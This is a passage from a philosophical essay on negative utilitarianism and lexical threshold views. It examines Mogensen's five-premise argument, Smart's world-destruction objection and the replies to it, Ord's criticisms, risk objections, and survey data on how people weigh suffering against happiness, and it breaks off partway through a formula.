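Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) describes a beautiful, happy city whose good fortune depends on the misery of one child. The child lives in a locked room, half starved and covered in sores. If anyone relieved the child's misery, the city's happiness would end that day. All the citizens eventually learn of the arrangement. Most come to accept it, but now and then someone leaves alone and never returns.

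Many readers sympathise with those who leave. Mayerfeld, discussing William James's similar case from 1891, suggests that such reactions support a lexical view. On this interpretation, these readers believe, perhaps without having put it into words, that no amount of happiness could make up for suffering as deep as the child's.

*The weight of suffering* (Andreas Mogensen, 2022) offers a different explanation: the citizens wrong the child by using her as a means to their own happiness, and the people who leave refuse to be complicit. One can accept this without believing that the world would be better if both the child's misery and the city's happiness were gone. It also explains why leaving seems admirable even though it doesn't help the child. Someone who wanted to bring about the better outcome would have to stay and free her.

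Mogensen changes the story to test his explanation. The child now lives in a distant country, and the happiness of Omelas does not depend on her misery, but the effort to rescue her would destroy that happiness. He no longer finds it obvious that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her there. Mayerfeld disagrees, reporting that he still has the intuition when nobody uses the victim's suffering as a means.

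The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* objects to this test because destroying a city's happiness may be bad for reasons other than the loss of happiness, and because people tend to favour whatever already exists. A fairer test would start with an empty world and ask whether to create the happy city together with the miserable child, or nobody at all. A lexical threshold view is a claim about what happiness can outweigh, and this version tests that claim without involving wrongdoing or destruction.

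The Center's other objection is that the child's life, though horrific, is far from the worst possible, and a lexical threshold view can set its threshold at something worse. If it does, people's willingness to create the city doesn't count against the view, but its defenders can no longer use the sympathy of Le Guin's readers as evidence for it.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

In 1984 Parfit showed that adding up welfare implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: however good the lives of ten billion people are, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. In the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the larger population also includes many terrible lives and is still better.

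A hypothetical world has one billion people with wonderful lives, at +100 each. A second world has one billion people in torment, at −100 each, and another 201 billion whose lives are barely worth living, at +1 each. The first world's total is 100 billion. The second world's total is −100 billion + 201 billion = 101 billion, so a classical utilitarian must judge the second world better.

Even if suffering is given more weight, enough barely good lives can still make the second world better, as long as the exchange ratio is fixed. If each terrible life counts ten times over, this takes slightly more than 1,100 billion barely good lives instead of 201 billion. On a lexical view, no number of barely good lives is enough.

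On the classical view, a life with 1,001 units of bliss and 1,000 units of agony is also barely good, because it comes to +1. Everyone in the second world could therefore suffer terribly, and its total would be the same.

According to the argument from this case, an acceptable theory must rank the first world higher, and no theory can do so if it lets happiness offset suffering at a fixed ratio. But someone can accept both premises without adopting a lexical view. Arrhenius and Bykvist's theory, for example, puts a ceiling on the total value of happiness. If each of the 201 billion barely good lives is worth 1 and the second factor is 0.9, their combined value is less than 10, which cannot come close to offsetting a billion lives in torment.

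Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears argued in 2018 that every plausible theory implies either the Very Repugnant Conclusion or something very similar, so they think that repugnance is not a reason to reject any particular theory. The strict negative view has its own version. Suppose a trillion people each have 10 units of suffering, and a policy would reduce this by 0.01 units each while creating a million new people who suffer 1,000 units each. The policy removes ten billion units of suffering and adds one billion, so it is an improvement on the strict view, although none of the trillion would notice the difference.

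A lexical threshold view rules out this policy if 1,000 units is beyond the threshold. But it also requires letting any number of people suffer just short of the threshold if that would spare one person from suffering just beyond it. Defenders of suffering-focused views say that these results are less repugnant than the original, because the people who benefit at least get relief from something bad, rather than extra happiness they did not need. It is doubtful that this makes much difference when the relief is too small to notice. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is a real problem for adding up happiness and suffering at a fixed ratio, but adding up suffering alone leads to a similar problem.

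### Deriving a threshold from five premises

The arguments so far each rely on a reaction to a particular case, but Mogensen derives a lexical threshold view from general principles for comparing populations. The Global Priorities Institute in Oxford released his paper in 2022, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published it in 2024. He wants to find out what we would have to give up to reject each premise, and does not claim that anyone should accept the conclusion.

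His argument is about how good or bad whole lives are. Some lives are worth living and have a positive level of welfare, while others are not worth living and have a negative level. Write [tortured] for one person with an extremely bad life, and n[lousy] for n people whose lives are almost, but not quite, worth living. A plus sign puts different people together in one population. "A ≽ B" means that population A is at least as good as population B, and "A ≻ B" means that A is better. The five premises are:

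- *Completeness:* for any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity:* if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Separability:* adding the same people to two populations never changes which is better. A ≽ B if and only if A + C ≽ B + C.
- *No Reverse Repugnant Conclusion:* there is some number m of tortured lives that is worse than any number of lousy lives. In symbols, n[lousy] ≻ m[tortured] for every n.
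- *Outweighability:* enough lives that are not worth living can always outweigh any group of good lives. For any existing population X, any group Y of people with good lives, and any negative level of welfare, there is some number n of people at that level such that X is better than X with Y and those n people added.

The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion is the opposite of the fourth premise. Tim Mulgan described it in 2002 by imagining ten billion people living long lives of excruciating agony. On the total view, a world in which a vast number of people have lives just short of being worth living would be even worse. Many people find that hard to believe. Many also find it plausible that no lives are so good that we should accept any number of bad lives for their sake.

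The proof begins by reducing the number of tortured lives from m to one. Suppose that some number k of lousy lives is not better than a single tortured life.

1. By completeness, [tortured] ≽ k[lousy].
2. Add one tortured life to both sides. By separability, 2[tortured] ≽ k[lousy] + [tortured].
3. Go back to line 1 and add k lousy lives to both sides. By separability, k[lousy] + [tortured] ≽ 2k[lousy].
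4. By transitivity, lines 2 and 3 give 2[tortured] ≽ 2k[lousy].
5. Repeating these steps gives 3[tortured] ≽ 3k[lousy], and eventually m[tortured] ≽ mk[lousy].

Line 5 contradicts the fourth premise, that m tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy ones. For example, if one tortured life were no worse than a thousand lousy lives, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion lousy ones. So the supposition is false, and one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives.

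The rest of the proof considers any population X and any group Y of people with good lives, however many and however happy they are.

1. By outweighability, there is some n for which X ≻ X + Y + n[lousy].
2. By the first part of the proof, n[lousy] ≻ [tortured].
3. Add X and Y to both sides. By separability, X + Y + n[lousy] ≻ X + Y + [tortured].
4. By transitivity, lines 1 and 3 give X ≻ X + Y + [tortured].

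Enough lousy lives can outweigh any amount of happiness, and one tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives. So no number of happy people can make up for adding a single tortured life.

Mogensen's conclusion covers only lives that are extremely bad as a whole, so it is narrower than the lexical threshold view of the previous section, which applied to single experiences. A man who suffers terrible burns at twenty and then has sixty good years may have a life well worth living, so he could be one of the people in Y. The conclusion also only ranks populations, and someone could accept it without being a utilitarian or thinking that people should always bring about the best outcome. Mogensen considers its apparent support for human extinction to be its greatest drawback.

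### Rejecting completeness, transitivity or separability

Mogensen cannot take seriously giving up transitivity, although some philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, have argued against the principle. He finds separability nearly as compelling. Without it, a couple's decision about whether to have a child could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, since ancient Egyptians are part of the total population. Parfit used this example against theories that judge a population by its average welfare. Arrhenius and Bykvist's theory has the same difficulty, because the value it gives to one more good life depends on how many better lives there are.

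Completeness is much easier to doubt. Perhaps two populations can be so different that neither is better, yet they aren't exactly equally good. Several paradoxes arise for agents whose preferences have such gaps. Mogensen still thinks rejecting completeness is plausible, although doing so doesn't achieve much.

The proof uses completeness only to get from m tortured lives to one. Without that step, the second part still shows that no amount of happiness can make up for adding m tortured lives. If m is ten billion, as in Mulgan's example, those lives could still be a tiny fraction of the future population. One estimate that Mogensen cites, which its author based on conservative assumptions, puts the expected number of future people at 10²⁸, a billion billion times as many.

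Even for a single tortured life, the other four premises imply the uncomfortable result that X + Y + [tortured] is never at least as good as X. Someone who rejects completeness can deny that adding the happy people and the tortured one makes the world worse, but she still can't say that it makes the world better or leaves it equally good.

### Accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion

Classical utilitarians accept the other four premises but reject the fourth, so the proof does not apply to them. If a tortured life has a value of −1,000 and a lousy life has a value of −1, then 1,001 lousy lives are worse than one tortured life. The same goes for a utilitarian with a fixed exchange ratio above 1, because the ratio multiplies both numbers.

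The argument is aimed at people who believe that enough lousy lives can outweigh any amount of happiness, but that no number of them can be as bad as torture. They want slight misfortunes to add up in the first comparison but not in the second. Both beliefs are attractive, but someone who adds up welfare has good reason to hold the first and reject the second.

Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson wrote in 2005 that they could not see why the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant. A lousy life is bad for the person who lives it, and the conclusion concerns an enormous number of such lives. Mogensen says nothing new about whether the conclusion is acceptable in itself, but he thinks his argument gives people a reason to accept it.

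The fourth premise also has a problem when outcomes are uncertain. If one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives, it is unclear how to compare a one-in-a-billion risk of one tortured life with the certainty of a million lousy ones. If the risk is always worse, the smallest chance of torture dominates every decision; otherwise, defenders of the premise must explain why a small enough probability removes the priority. Michael Huemer argued in 2010 that theories with lexical priorities cannot handle risk without absurd results, though others have since tried to show how they can.

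Someone might try to reject the fourth premise without accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion by saying that a group of tortured lives and a large enough group of lousy lives are not comparable. If adding a life not worth living always makes things worse, which is very plausible, she must then give up completeness as well. And if she keeps the other premises, there is still some number of tortured lives that no amount of happiness can outweigh, in the sense that adding both is never at least as good as leaving the world alone.

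A theory can accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion and still imply that no amount of happiness outweighs some tortured lives. On Arrhenius and Bykvist's theory, enough lousy lives are worse than a tortured one. But if the combined value of all good lives has a ceiling of 1,000, no number of happy people can make up for a single life at −1,000 or below. Total utilitarians avoid this because they limit neither the total value of good lives nor the total badness of bad ones.

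### Lives good enough to justify any number of lousy ones

The remaining option is to reject outweighability and hold that some lives are so good that adding them is worthwhile even if any number of lousy lives come with them. Lexical total utilitarianism is a theory of this kind. It still adds up everyone's welfare, but represents each person's welfare with two numbers. The first, roughly, measures how the person's life goes in deep and important respects, such as autonomy or meaning. The second measures how it goes in more trivial respects. The theory ranks populations by the total of the first numbers and uses the total of the second only to break ties.

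Suppose an excellent life is (3, 5), a lousy life is (0, −1) and a tortured life is (−4, −2). Adding one excellent life and a trillion lousy ones gives a first total of 3 and a second total of about minus a trillion. The addition makes the world better because the first total is positive, so outweighability is false. Adding one tortured life and two excellent ones gives (−4 + 6, −2 + 10) = (2, 8), which also makes the world better, so enough happiness of the right kind can outweigh even torture.

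The other four premises hold. No number of lousy lives is as bad as one tortured life, because lousy lives never affect the first total. The theory also avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion, since barely good lives, at (0, 1), cannot make up for a single tortured one. Someone who finds that conclusion intolerable can therefore still give suffering and happiness equal weight, if she gives deep goods and bads priority over shallow ones.

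The theory has problems too. Suppose a series of lives runs from a lousy one to a tortured one, each only slightly worse than the life before. Somewhere in the series the first number drops below zero, and a single life from that point on is worse than any number of lives from the start. Jacob Nebel has proposed a more complicated ordering, on which a very small lead in the first total is not enough by itself to make one population better than another. Some populations cannot be compared on his ordering, so completeness also fails. The problem of risk applies to any theory that gives one kind of good priority over another.

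Mogensen thinks that philosophers have paid little attention to outweighability, and that their views about it may be less settled than their views about the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. He also thinks that whether the world today contains more good than bad could depend on it. Most sentient creatures are animals with short lives. A cod can produce a million young, almost all of which die before maturity, and many of those lives may not be worth living. The United States alone produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007. In one study, about 28 percent of such birds had some pain from leg problems shortly before slaughter, and 3.3 percent could hardly walk. F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, who studied the welfare of farm animals, judged that these birds have lives worth living on the whole, and Mogensen suspects that they are at least close to right.

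If outweighability is true, enough slightly bad lives could outweigh everything good in the world. Rejecting it allows the best human lives to be worth more than all of those lives together, but this helps only if the animals' lives are slightly bad rather than deeply bad. A chicken that spends its last weeks in constant pain may have a negative first number, the one that takes priority in lexical total utilitarianism. Billions of such lives would then count in full against the best human ones.

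## Objections to negative utilitarianism, and the replies

The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism comes from R. N. Smart's 1958 reply to Popper, which also gave the theory its name. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Some people will certainly suffer if humanity survives, and using the weapon would prevent that suffering. A ruler whose only duty is to minimise suffering therefore has a duty to kill everyone, and Smart offers this as a reason to reject the theory.

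### Which versions the argument reaches

Let H and S be the happiness and suffering the future will contain if the ruler does not use the weapon. If she uses it, both are zero. On the strict view, she should use it whenever S is above zero, even if the only suffering in an otherwise blissful future would be one person stubbing a toe. The same is true on the lexical view, because happiness only breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering.

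On the weighted view, she should use the weapon only if kS is greater than H. Suppose the future will contain 600 units of happiness (H) and 200 of suffering (S). At an exchange ratio (k) of 2, the future is worth 600 − 400 = 200, so she should not use the weapon. At a ratio of 5, it is worth 600 − 1,000 = −400, so she should. Even a classical utilitarian would have to use the weapon if S were greater than H. J. J. C. Smart thought that only a classical utilitarian as gloomy as Schopenhauer could reach that conclusion. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, disagrees because future suffering could outweigh future happiness even if people alive today are happy on the whole.

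The sum should also include animals, and nobody knows how good or bad their lives are. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. F. Bailey Norwood gave chickens raised for meat a 3, and Sara Shields gave them a −8. They nearly agreed about caged hens, at −8 and −7. So a weighted negative utilitarian who knew her own k exactly could still be unsure whether Smart's argument applied to her.

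The argument also applies to a lexical threshold view if the future is certain to contain suffering beyond the threshold. Mogensen gives two reasons why it has less force against this view than against the strict one. First, someone could set the threshold at a life so wretched that it may never occur. Second, his own version only ranks populations, so a person could accept it and still think that humanity has a claim to continue that doesn't depend on adding up welfare.

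Arrhenius and Bykvist use the example of a ruler who could painlessly destroy humanity to object to strong versions of negative utilitarianism, but the objection also applies to their own theory. Their theory puts a ceiling on the value of good lives, so it too ranks an empty future above the real one if enough bad lives lie ahead.

### Replies that the weapon would not minimise suffering

The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, who described himself as "sort of negative utilitarian", answered in 1963 that life could evolve again, perhaps in a worse form. To be sure of ending suffering, the ruler would have to destroy the possibility of life, which no human can do. J. J. C. Smart replied in his 1989 essay that the higher forms of life may have needed a long run of lucky accidents and might never return. Even if they did, the Earth could be free of pain for hundreds of millions of years first. The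 ruler's duty is to reduce suffering as far as she can, even if she can't abolish it for ever. Smart is right, unless there is reason to expect that the second round of evolution would be much worse than the first.

David Pearce, a British writer who wants to use biotechnology to end suffering in all animals, argues that nobody could plan the extinction of sentient life painlessly, since even discussing the plan would cause distress. He adds that only humans or their descendants could relieve the suffering of wild animals, so if the ruler killed only humans, the animals would go on starving and eating one another.

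The second argument is the better one, because it applies to the weapon as Smart described it. But a critic can change the example so that the weapon kills every animal too. On the strict view, Pearce's programme would then be worse than using the weapon, because it would take centuries to achieve what the weapon achieves at once, and there would be a great deal of suffering in the meantime. Pearce could answer that people who survive might one day prevent suffering on other planets too. Knutsson mentions this possibility, but also the possibility that people who settled other planets would spread suffering there.

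Another reply is that negative utilitarians should cooperate with people who hold other values. Almost everyone would hate to see the world destroyed, and hardly anyone objects to many of the other ways to reduce suffering. A movement that threatened what everybody else cares about would soon lose any influence it had. This gives actual negative utilitarians a very good reason to be peaceful, but Smart's ruler won't need anyone's cooperation after she uses the weapon.

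Knutsson describes a version of the reply that could apply even to her. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents who think as she does and face similar choices, so her decision is evidence about theirs. If she overrides what everyone around her values, she should think it more likely that the others do the same in their worlds, perhaps in ways she would consider terrible. The argument depends on how many such agents there are and how much is at stake in their decisions, and she can't check either.

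Some utilitarians say that a good person would develop a character that made her incapable of killing everyone, since people with such characters generally do more good. Knutsson rejects this defence because the killing would still be right under the theory, even if the best sort of person could not bring herself to do it. The best character may also differ from person to person, and if the theory ever requires people to stop and calculate, it would surely do so when the whole future is at stake.

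These replies all depend on facts that a critic can assume away, so they don't save the strict view as a principle. They matter more when critics say that negative utilitarians are dangerous. Ord, for example, writes that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means". His claim is about what the theory recommends in the real world, where violence causes suffering, attempts fail and other people fight back.

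### The wish to go on living, and the right to

Most people want to live, and many would regard being killed as the greatest evil that could happen to them. A negative preference utilitarian can therefore reply that the weapon, however painless, would frustrate billions of very strong preferences. Arrhenius and Bykvist object that a preference can be frustrated only if someone has it, and nobody would exist after the explosion. They add that even if the frustration does count, it is a lesser evil than all the preferences that would go unsatisfied if humanity continued.

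If a man is worse off when his friends mock him behind his back, then a preference can be frustrated without the person noticing. It is a small step from there to say that the preferences of the dead still count. Defenders have also suggested counting unfinished life goals, since people leave more of them behind the earlier they die.

The other criticism is harder to answer. Suppose that killing eight billion people frustrates 100 units of preference for each of them, for a total of 800 billion. If humanity survives, another trillion people will be born, each with 10 units of frustrated preferences over a lifetime, for a total of 10 trillion. Using the weapon still gives the smaller total. Those trillion people will also die, most of them wanting to live longer, so counting the wish to live increases their total too.

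Defenders reply that critics assume a particular kind of future. They correctly point out that on any view that counts something as bad, one can imagine a future so full of it that extinction would be better. But a classical utilitarian would reach this conclusion only about a very bad future, while a strict negative preference utilitarian would reach it even about an ordinary one.

*Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) revises negative utilitarianism by replacing its hedonistic theory of value with one based on needs, so that the doctrine will not require the end of all sentient life. A needs theory faces the same problem if it lets the unmet needs of future people outweigh the needs of the living. To avoid this, it must forbid frustrating one person's needs to spare another's, but then it no longer only minimises total unmet need.

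The philosopher Clark Wolf adds an explicit prohibition. He combines the aim of reducing suffering with a theory of rights, on which policymakers have no right to decide whether other people's lives are worth living or whether they should live or die. The ruler therefore may not use the weapon, however much suffering that would prevent. This answers Smart's case and fits what most people think is wrong with the ruler. But the resulting view is no longer utilitarian, since it doesn't judge acts by their outcomes alone.

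It also leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill everyone on Earth in their sleep, and the ruler could deflect it by pressing a button. Leaving the button alone would violate nobody's right not to be killed, and on the strict view it would lead to the better outcome. Wolf would have to add a duty to rescue people that overrides the aim of reducing suffering.

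### Killing and replacing everyone

Knutsson's main reply is that classical utilitarianism faces an objection at least as serious. Dale Jamieson noted in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism because it seems to allow someone to kill everybody painlessly, as long as equally happy people take their place. If the replacements would be happier, the theory requires the killing.

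Suppose the present population and its descendants would have 600 units of happiness and 200 of suffering, a net total of 400. A ruler could kill them all and create other beings who would have 1,500 units of happiness and 1,000 of suffering, a net total of 500. A classical utilitarian would have to say that she should, while a strict negative utilitarian would forbid it because suffering would rise from 200 to 1,000. Torbjörn Tännsjö, who defends the classical view, does not propose killing anyone, but he has written hopefully about genetically improved people, and later artificial intelligences, taking humanity's place among the stars.

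Suppose that everyone lives in a paradise with no suffering, worth 1,000 units. A classical utilitarian must kill them if their replacements would have 1,001. The strict view permits the ruler either to kill them painlessly or to leave them alone, because suffering is zero in both cases.

A classical utilitarian might answer that her theory requires mass killing in fewer situations. Knutsson replies that it isn't clear how to count situations, and that each theory requires mass killing in some situations where the other doesn't. He also thinks killing to prevent something bad is generally less objectionable than killing to create something good. People accept putting down an injured animal, or shooting a man who is about to murder someone, but almost nobody would accept killing a person to make room for a happier one.

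Those examples don't carry over well to the ruler. The injured animal is in pain and the murderer is making the threat, but the ruler would kill billions of people who threaten nobody and want to live. Knutsson does establish that a classical utilitarian can't reject the negative view merely because it sometimes requires killing everyone, since classical utilitarianism sometimes does too. He doesn't claim that this makes negative utilitarianism true, and someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed can reject both theories for that reason.

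### A utopia and a rose thorn

Toby Ord's essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* is probably the most widely read criticism of negative utilitarianism after Smart's. Ord wrote it for friends in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He claims that no mainstream philosopher has ever supported the theory. Knutsson answers with a list that includes Watkins, Wolf, and Arrhenius and Bykvist, although most of them hold milder or modified versions. Ord's arguments don't depend on this claim, and he gives a separate argument against each version.

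Ord objects to the strict view by describing a utopia full of love and excitement, with no suffering. Something threatens to reduce its people to lives in which the only pleasures are potatoes and piped music. Nobody would suffer from the change, so a strict negative utilitarian would have no reason to prevent it, which Ord finds callous.

The lexical view does give her a reason, so Ord adds a case in which one of the utopians pricks her thumb on a thorn while smelling a rose, and thinks the scent was well worth it. If reducing everyone to potatoes and piped music would prevent the prick, the lexical view requires it. Suppose this would cut the happiness of a million utopians from 100 units each to 1, and the prick is 0.01 units of suffering. Someone with a weighted view would sacrifice those 99 million units of happiness to prevent the prick only if her exchange ratio were above 9.9 billion.

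The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* objects that Ord makes the change look like a loss. People tend to favour whatever already exists, and words like "threat" and "destroy" suggest that somebody gets hurt. The critique proposes starting with no world and choosing whether to create one with extreme bliss and a single prick or one where nobody is ever bothered by anything. It argues that choosing the second world then no longer seems crazy.

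This correction is fair, and it weakens Ord's examples somewhat. But on the strict view, there would be no reason to prefer the blissful world even without the pinprick, and choosing it with the pinprick would be wrong. Both claims are stronger than the claim that the untroubled world is an acceptable choice, and many people who start from an empty world will still reject them.

They are less likely to disagree if they doubt that pleasure is ever positive. Knutsson reports that when he examines his own experiences, he finds none that deserve to be called above neutral. After major accomplishments, he mainly felt relief. He suspects that his disagreement with people who report positive experiences is about what to call the feelings, and he doesn't insist that they are wrong about what they feel. If so, it is hard to see how either side could persuade the other, even by appealing to Ord's utopia.

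The Center also replies that the pricked woman's moment of pain is a real victim, and that another moment's pleasure doesn't obviously make up for it. Accepting this means treating the moments of her life almost as if they belonged to different people. She doesn't see it that way, since she would smell the rose again. Bruno Contestabile, reviewing Ord's essay on the website Socrethics, considers the refusal to let people offset their own pains the main objection to the strict view. His examples include having a child and the needle prick of a vaccination. The vaccination is a poor example, because the strict view approves of a needle prick that prevents a more painful illness.

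Ord also has a test for people who feel drawn to negative utilitarianism. Suppose they could either spare a very happy person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. If they would rather help the wretched person, they may care about those who are worse off, and not about suffering as such. The test counts against the strict and lexical views, but not against threshold views, because minor suffering has no priority under them.

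### Trades that everyone would accept

Ord thinks his best argument applies to every version of negative utilitarianism. People accept some suffering for the sake of happiness all the time, such as when they sprint for the bus to get to the theatre or sit through the end of a film although they are hungry. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, where a unit is a fixed contribution to how well a person's life goes. Everyone would gain 5 units. But a negative utilitarian who uses an exchange ratio of 3 would score the trade at 10 − 15 = −5, and so must say that it makes the world worse. The strict and lexical views also imply that the trade is bad, however much happiness it offers.

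Tännsjö made a similar argument against prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Suppose a doctor can save a patient who would then have 201 units of happiness and 101 of suffering, a balance of 100 in favour of living. If the doctor counts suffering twice, the total is 201 − 202 = −1, so she must let the patient die, even though the rest of the patient's life would be well worth living from the patient's own point of view.

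Knutsson denies that Ord's everyday examples are trades of suffering for happiness. A healthy person who sprints for a bus to get to a play may not suffer at all, and if she does, missing the play would also be unpleasant. Exercise prevents back pain and bad sleep. For an example that does trade suffering for happiness, Knutsson imagines someone who lets a medical company pay her to be made ill for a day and spends the money on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. He thinks it quite reasonable to call that trade a mistake.

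Accepting a day's illness for slightly better wine may be a mistake, but a classical utilitarian could agree, because the illness outweighs the small gain in pleasure. A better test of the strict view combines slight suffering with great happiness, as in Gloor's case of a minute's walk through the cold followed by two hours of the greatest pleasure. If the walk is at all unpleasant, the strict view requires staying in bed. Such clear-cut cases are rare, as Knutsson says, but Ord needs only one to make a point about the principle.

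People with a weighted view have a better reply. Ord assumes that suffering has extra moral weight but no extra weight in the person's own life. Someone could measure pleasure and pain in Tännsjö's noticeable steps and hold that suffering counts three times as much as happiness in a person's own life. Five steps of pain would then count as 15 against 10 steps of pleasure, so the trade would leave her 5 worse off, and a negative utilitarian who forbids it would be serving her interests. Knutsson adds that some people reject the idea of value for an individual altogether, and they would deny that anything can be worse "for everyone" in Ord's sense.

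If people know exactly what the trade involves and still want it, a negative utilitarian who gives this reply has to say that they are wrong about their own good. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that classical utilitarians have the same problem in reverse. If everyone would rather do without 10 units of intense pleasure than go through 5 units of intense pain, a classical utilitarian has to say that they should accept the pain for the pleasure. Both sides can add that forcing people to make better trades would usually do more harm than good. But neither can claim that its fixed ratio always matches what people want for themselves, because people want different things.

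### From torture to a mild ache in ninety-nine steps

Lexical threshold views avoid the rose thorn objection, because a pinprick is below any sensible threshold. Ord argues against them using a long series of pains, each hardly distinguishable from the one before. In the following version, which needs very few assumptions, severity runs from level 100 (torture) down to level 1 (a mild ache).

1. An hour at level 100 is terrible, but ten hours at level 99 would be worse, because the pain is almost the same and lasts ten times as long.
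2. By the same reasoning, a hundred hours at level 98 would be worse than ten hours at level 99.
3. After ninety-nine steps of this kind, the result is 10⁹⁹ hours at level 1.
4. If each step makes things worse, the last pain in the series is worse than the first. So a mild ache, if it lasts long enough, is worse than an hour of torture.

Those who hold a threshold view deny the conclusion, so they must reject one of the steps or give up the transitivity of "worse than". If the threshold lies between levels 60 and 59, an hour at level 60 is worse than any length of time at level 59, even though the sufferer can barely tell the two levels apart.

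Ord's own version compares how many times worse one pain is than another. Suppose a million people in agony are at most ten times as badly off as a million people at the next level of pain down, and the same holds for each of the ninety-nine steps down to a pinprick. Then agony for a million people is at most 10⁹⁹ times as bad as a pinprick for each of them, and at most 10¹⁰⁵ times as bad as one pinprick for one person. If a happy year outweighs one pinprick, and happy years add up without limit, then 10¹⁰⁵ happy years outweigh the agony of a million people. Someone with a threshold view must reject an assumption about the steps between pains, the adding up of pinpricks, or the value of happiness.

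Knutsson and the Center for Reducing Suffering reply that someone with a threshold view doesn't have to call any pain "infinitely worse" than another, only to hold that some suffering is worse than any amount of something milder. The Center adds that Ord assumes that real numbers can represent all values and that those values simply add up, which a lexical view denies. This is a good answer to Ord's multiplication, but not to the argument about hours of pain, which doesn't depend on how much worse one pain is than another. That argument requires only that ten hours at one level be worse than an hour at the next.

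Another answer is that the threshold is vague. Losing one hair doesn't make a man bald, but some men are bald and others aren't. There may likewise be no exact point at which pain becomes too severe for milder pain to outweigh. This explains why nobody can say which step fails, but it doesn't tell people what to do. Suppose a woman faces 10⁹⁹ hours of mild aching, and a doctor repeatedly offers to make the pain one level worse and ten times shorter. If she accepts every time, she ends up being tortured for an hour, which she considers worse than the aching. She has to refuse at some point, but her view gives her no particular reason to accept one offer and refuse the next.

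Some philosophers think that when two pains in the middle of the series are compared, neither is worse than the other, but they aren't equally bad either. If so, the chain of comparisons breaks without any sudden jump. This view rejects completeness, the assumption that lets Mogensen's proof go from many tortured lives to one.

People who reject thresholds must also accept that a mild ache can be worse than torture if it lasts long enough, and 10⁹⁹ hours is vastly longer than the universe has existed. Ord would say that nobody should trust a reaction to such numbers, since people struggle to feel any difference even between a million sufferers and a billion. The Center replies that one could equally distrust the feeling that tiny pains keep adding up. The large numbers weaken both intuitions, so the argument depends on whether a barely noticeable change can make such a difference. This seems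 less plausible than a very long ache being terrible, but it isn't obviously false.

Knutsson mentions another option that needs no gap between neighbouring pains, so every pain can be a finite number of times as bad as the next. It puts a ceiling on the value of happiness, as Arrhenius and Bykvist's theory does. If the ceiling is 1 million units, happiness can outweigh suffering worth −500,000, but not suffering worth −2 million. The drawback is that the limit applies to total suffering, whatever its severity. If a pinprick is worth −1, no amount of happiness can outweigh two million pinpricks, and most people attracted to a threshold did not intend it to cover such mild pains.

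### Small risks of terrible suffering

The remaining objection concerns risk. Michael Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that when outcomes are uncertain, theories with lexical priorities are in danger of becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. The objection applies to lexical and threshold views, but a strict negative utilitarian can minimise expected suffering, and a weighted one can multiply expected suffering by k.

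In the example of the town choosing an evening event, suppose a stray rocket might burn a spectator but probably won't. If the town council holds a threshold view and a burn is beyond the threshold, how likely must the burn be before preventing it takes priority over everyone's enjoyment?

If the priority covers only suffering that is certain, it never applies, because accidents are never certain. If any probability is enough, it applies even to a concert, where somebody could fall down the stairs. The council would then have to choose whichever event carried the smaller risk, even if the risks differed only in the tenth decimal place, and people's enjoyment of the event would almost never matter.

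The council could ignore any risk below 1 percent. Suppose the organisers of two separate displays ask for permission, and each display has a 0.6 percent chance of burning someone. The council could allow either display on its own, because each risk is below the limit. But it could not allow both, because the chance of at least one burn would then be 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2 percent.

Mogensen cites several attempts to adapt lexical theories to risk, including one by Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019). One approach is to represent the value of an outcome with more than one number and to disregard risks below some very small probability. This keeps the priority in serious cases and lets people ignore far-fetched ones. To deal with the two displays, the council could also apply its limit to a whole year's plan rather than to each event. It would then have to decide how long a period a plan should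 cover. Over a century of fireworks, even a tiny risk per display adds up to more than 1 percent, and once the town had reached its limit, it could never hold another display.

The view with a ceiling on happiness needs no such limit, because it can use ordinary expected values. Suppose an evening of fireworks adds 1,000 units of value and a particular kind of burn is worth −2 million. The display is worth holding if the chance of the burn is below 1 in 2,000. If the burn were certain, no amount of happiness could justify the display, because happiness is never worth more than 1 million. But the display's value depends on how happy everyone already is. In a world close to the ceiling, it might add only a hundredth of a unit, and the council would have to cancel it over a 1 in 100 million risk of the burn.

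## How much weight people give to suffering

Philosophers on both sides of this debate appeal to what people find intuitive, usually without surveying anyone. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments, with 5,776 people, on how the general public weighs happiness against suffering. (Mogensen, whose five premises lead to a threshold view, was one of the four researchers.) In the experiments that asked participants to trade one directly against the other, they gave suffering more weight on average, but how much more depended heavily on the question.

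### From a percentage to an exchange ratio

In Study 1a, 474 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some of these people are always extremely happy, with feelings like those of falling in love. The others are always extremely unhappy, with feelings like those of being tortured. Participants filled in the percentage of happy people the world would need for its existence to be better than its non-existence. One group's mean answer was 75.6 percent. (The other group answered a question about time within a single life.)

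To turn this into an exchange ratio, let p be the share of happy people, h the happiness of each and s the suffering of each of the others. The world is exactly on the borderline when p × h = k × (1 − p) × s, so

k = p/(1 − p) × h/s.

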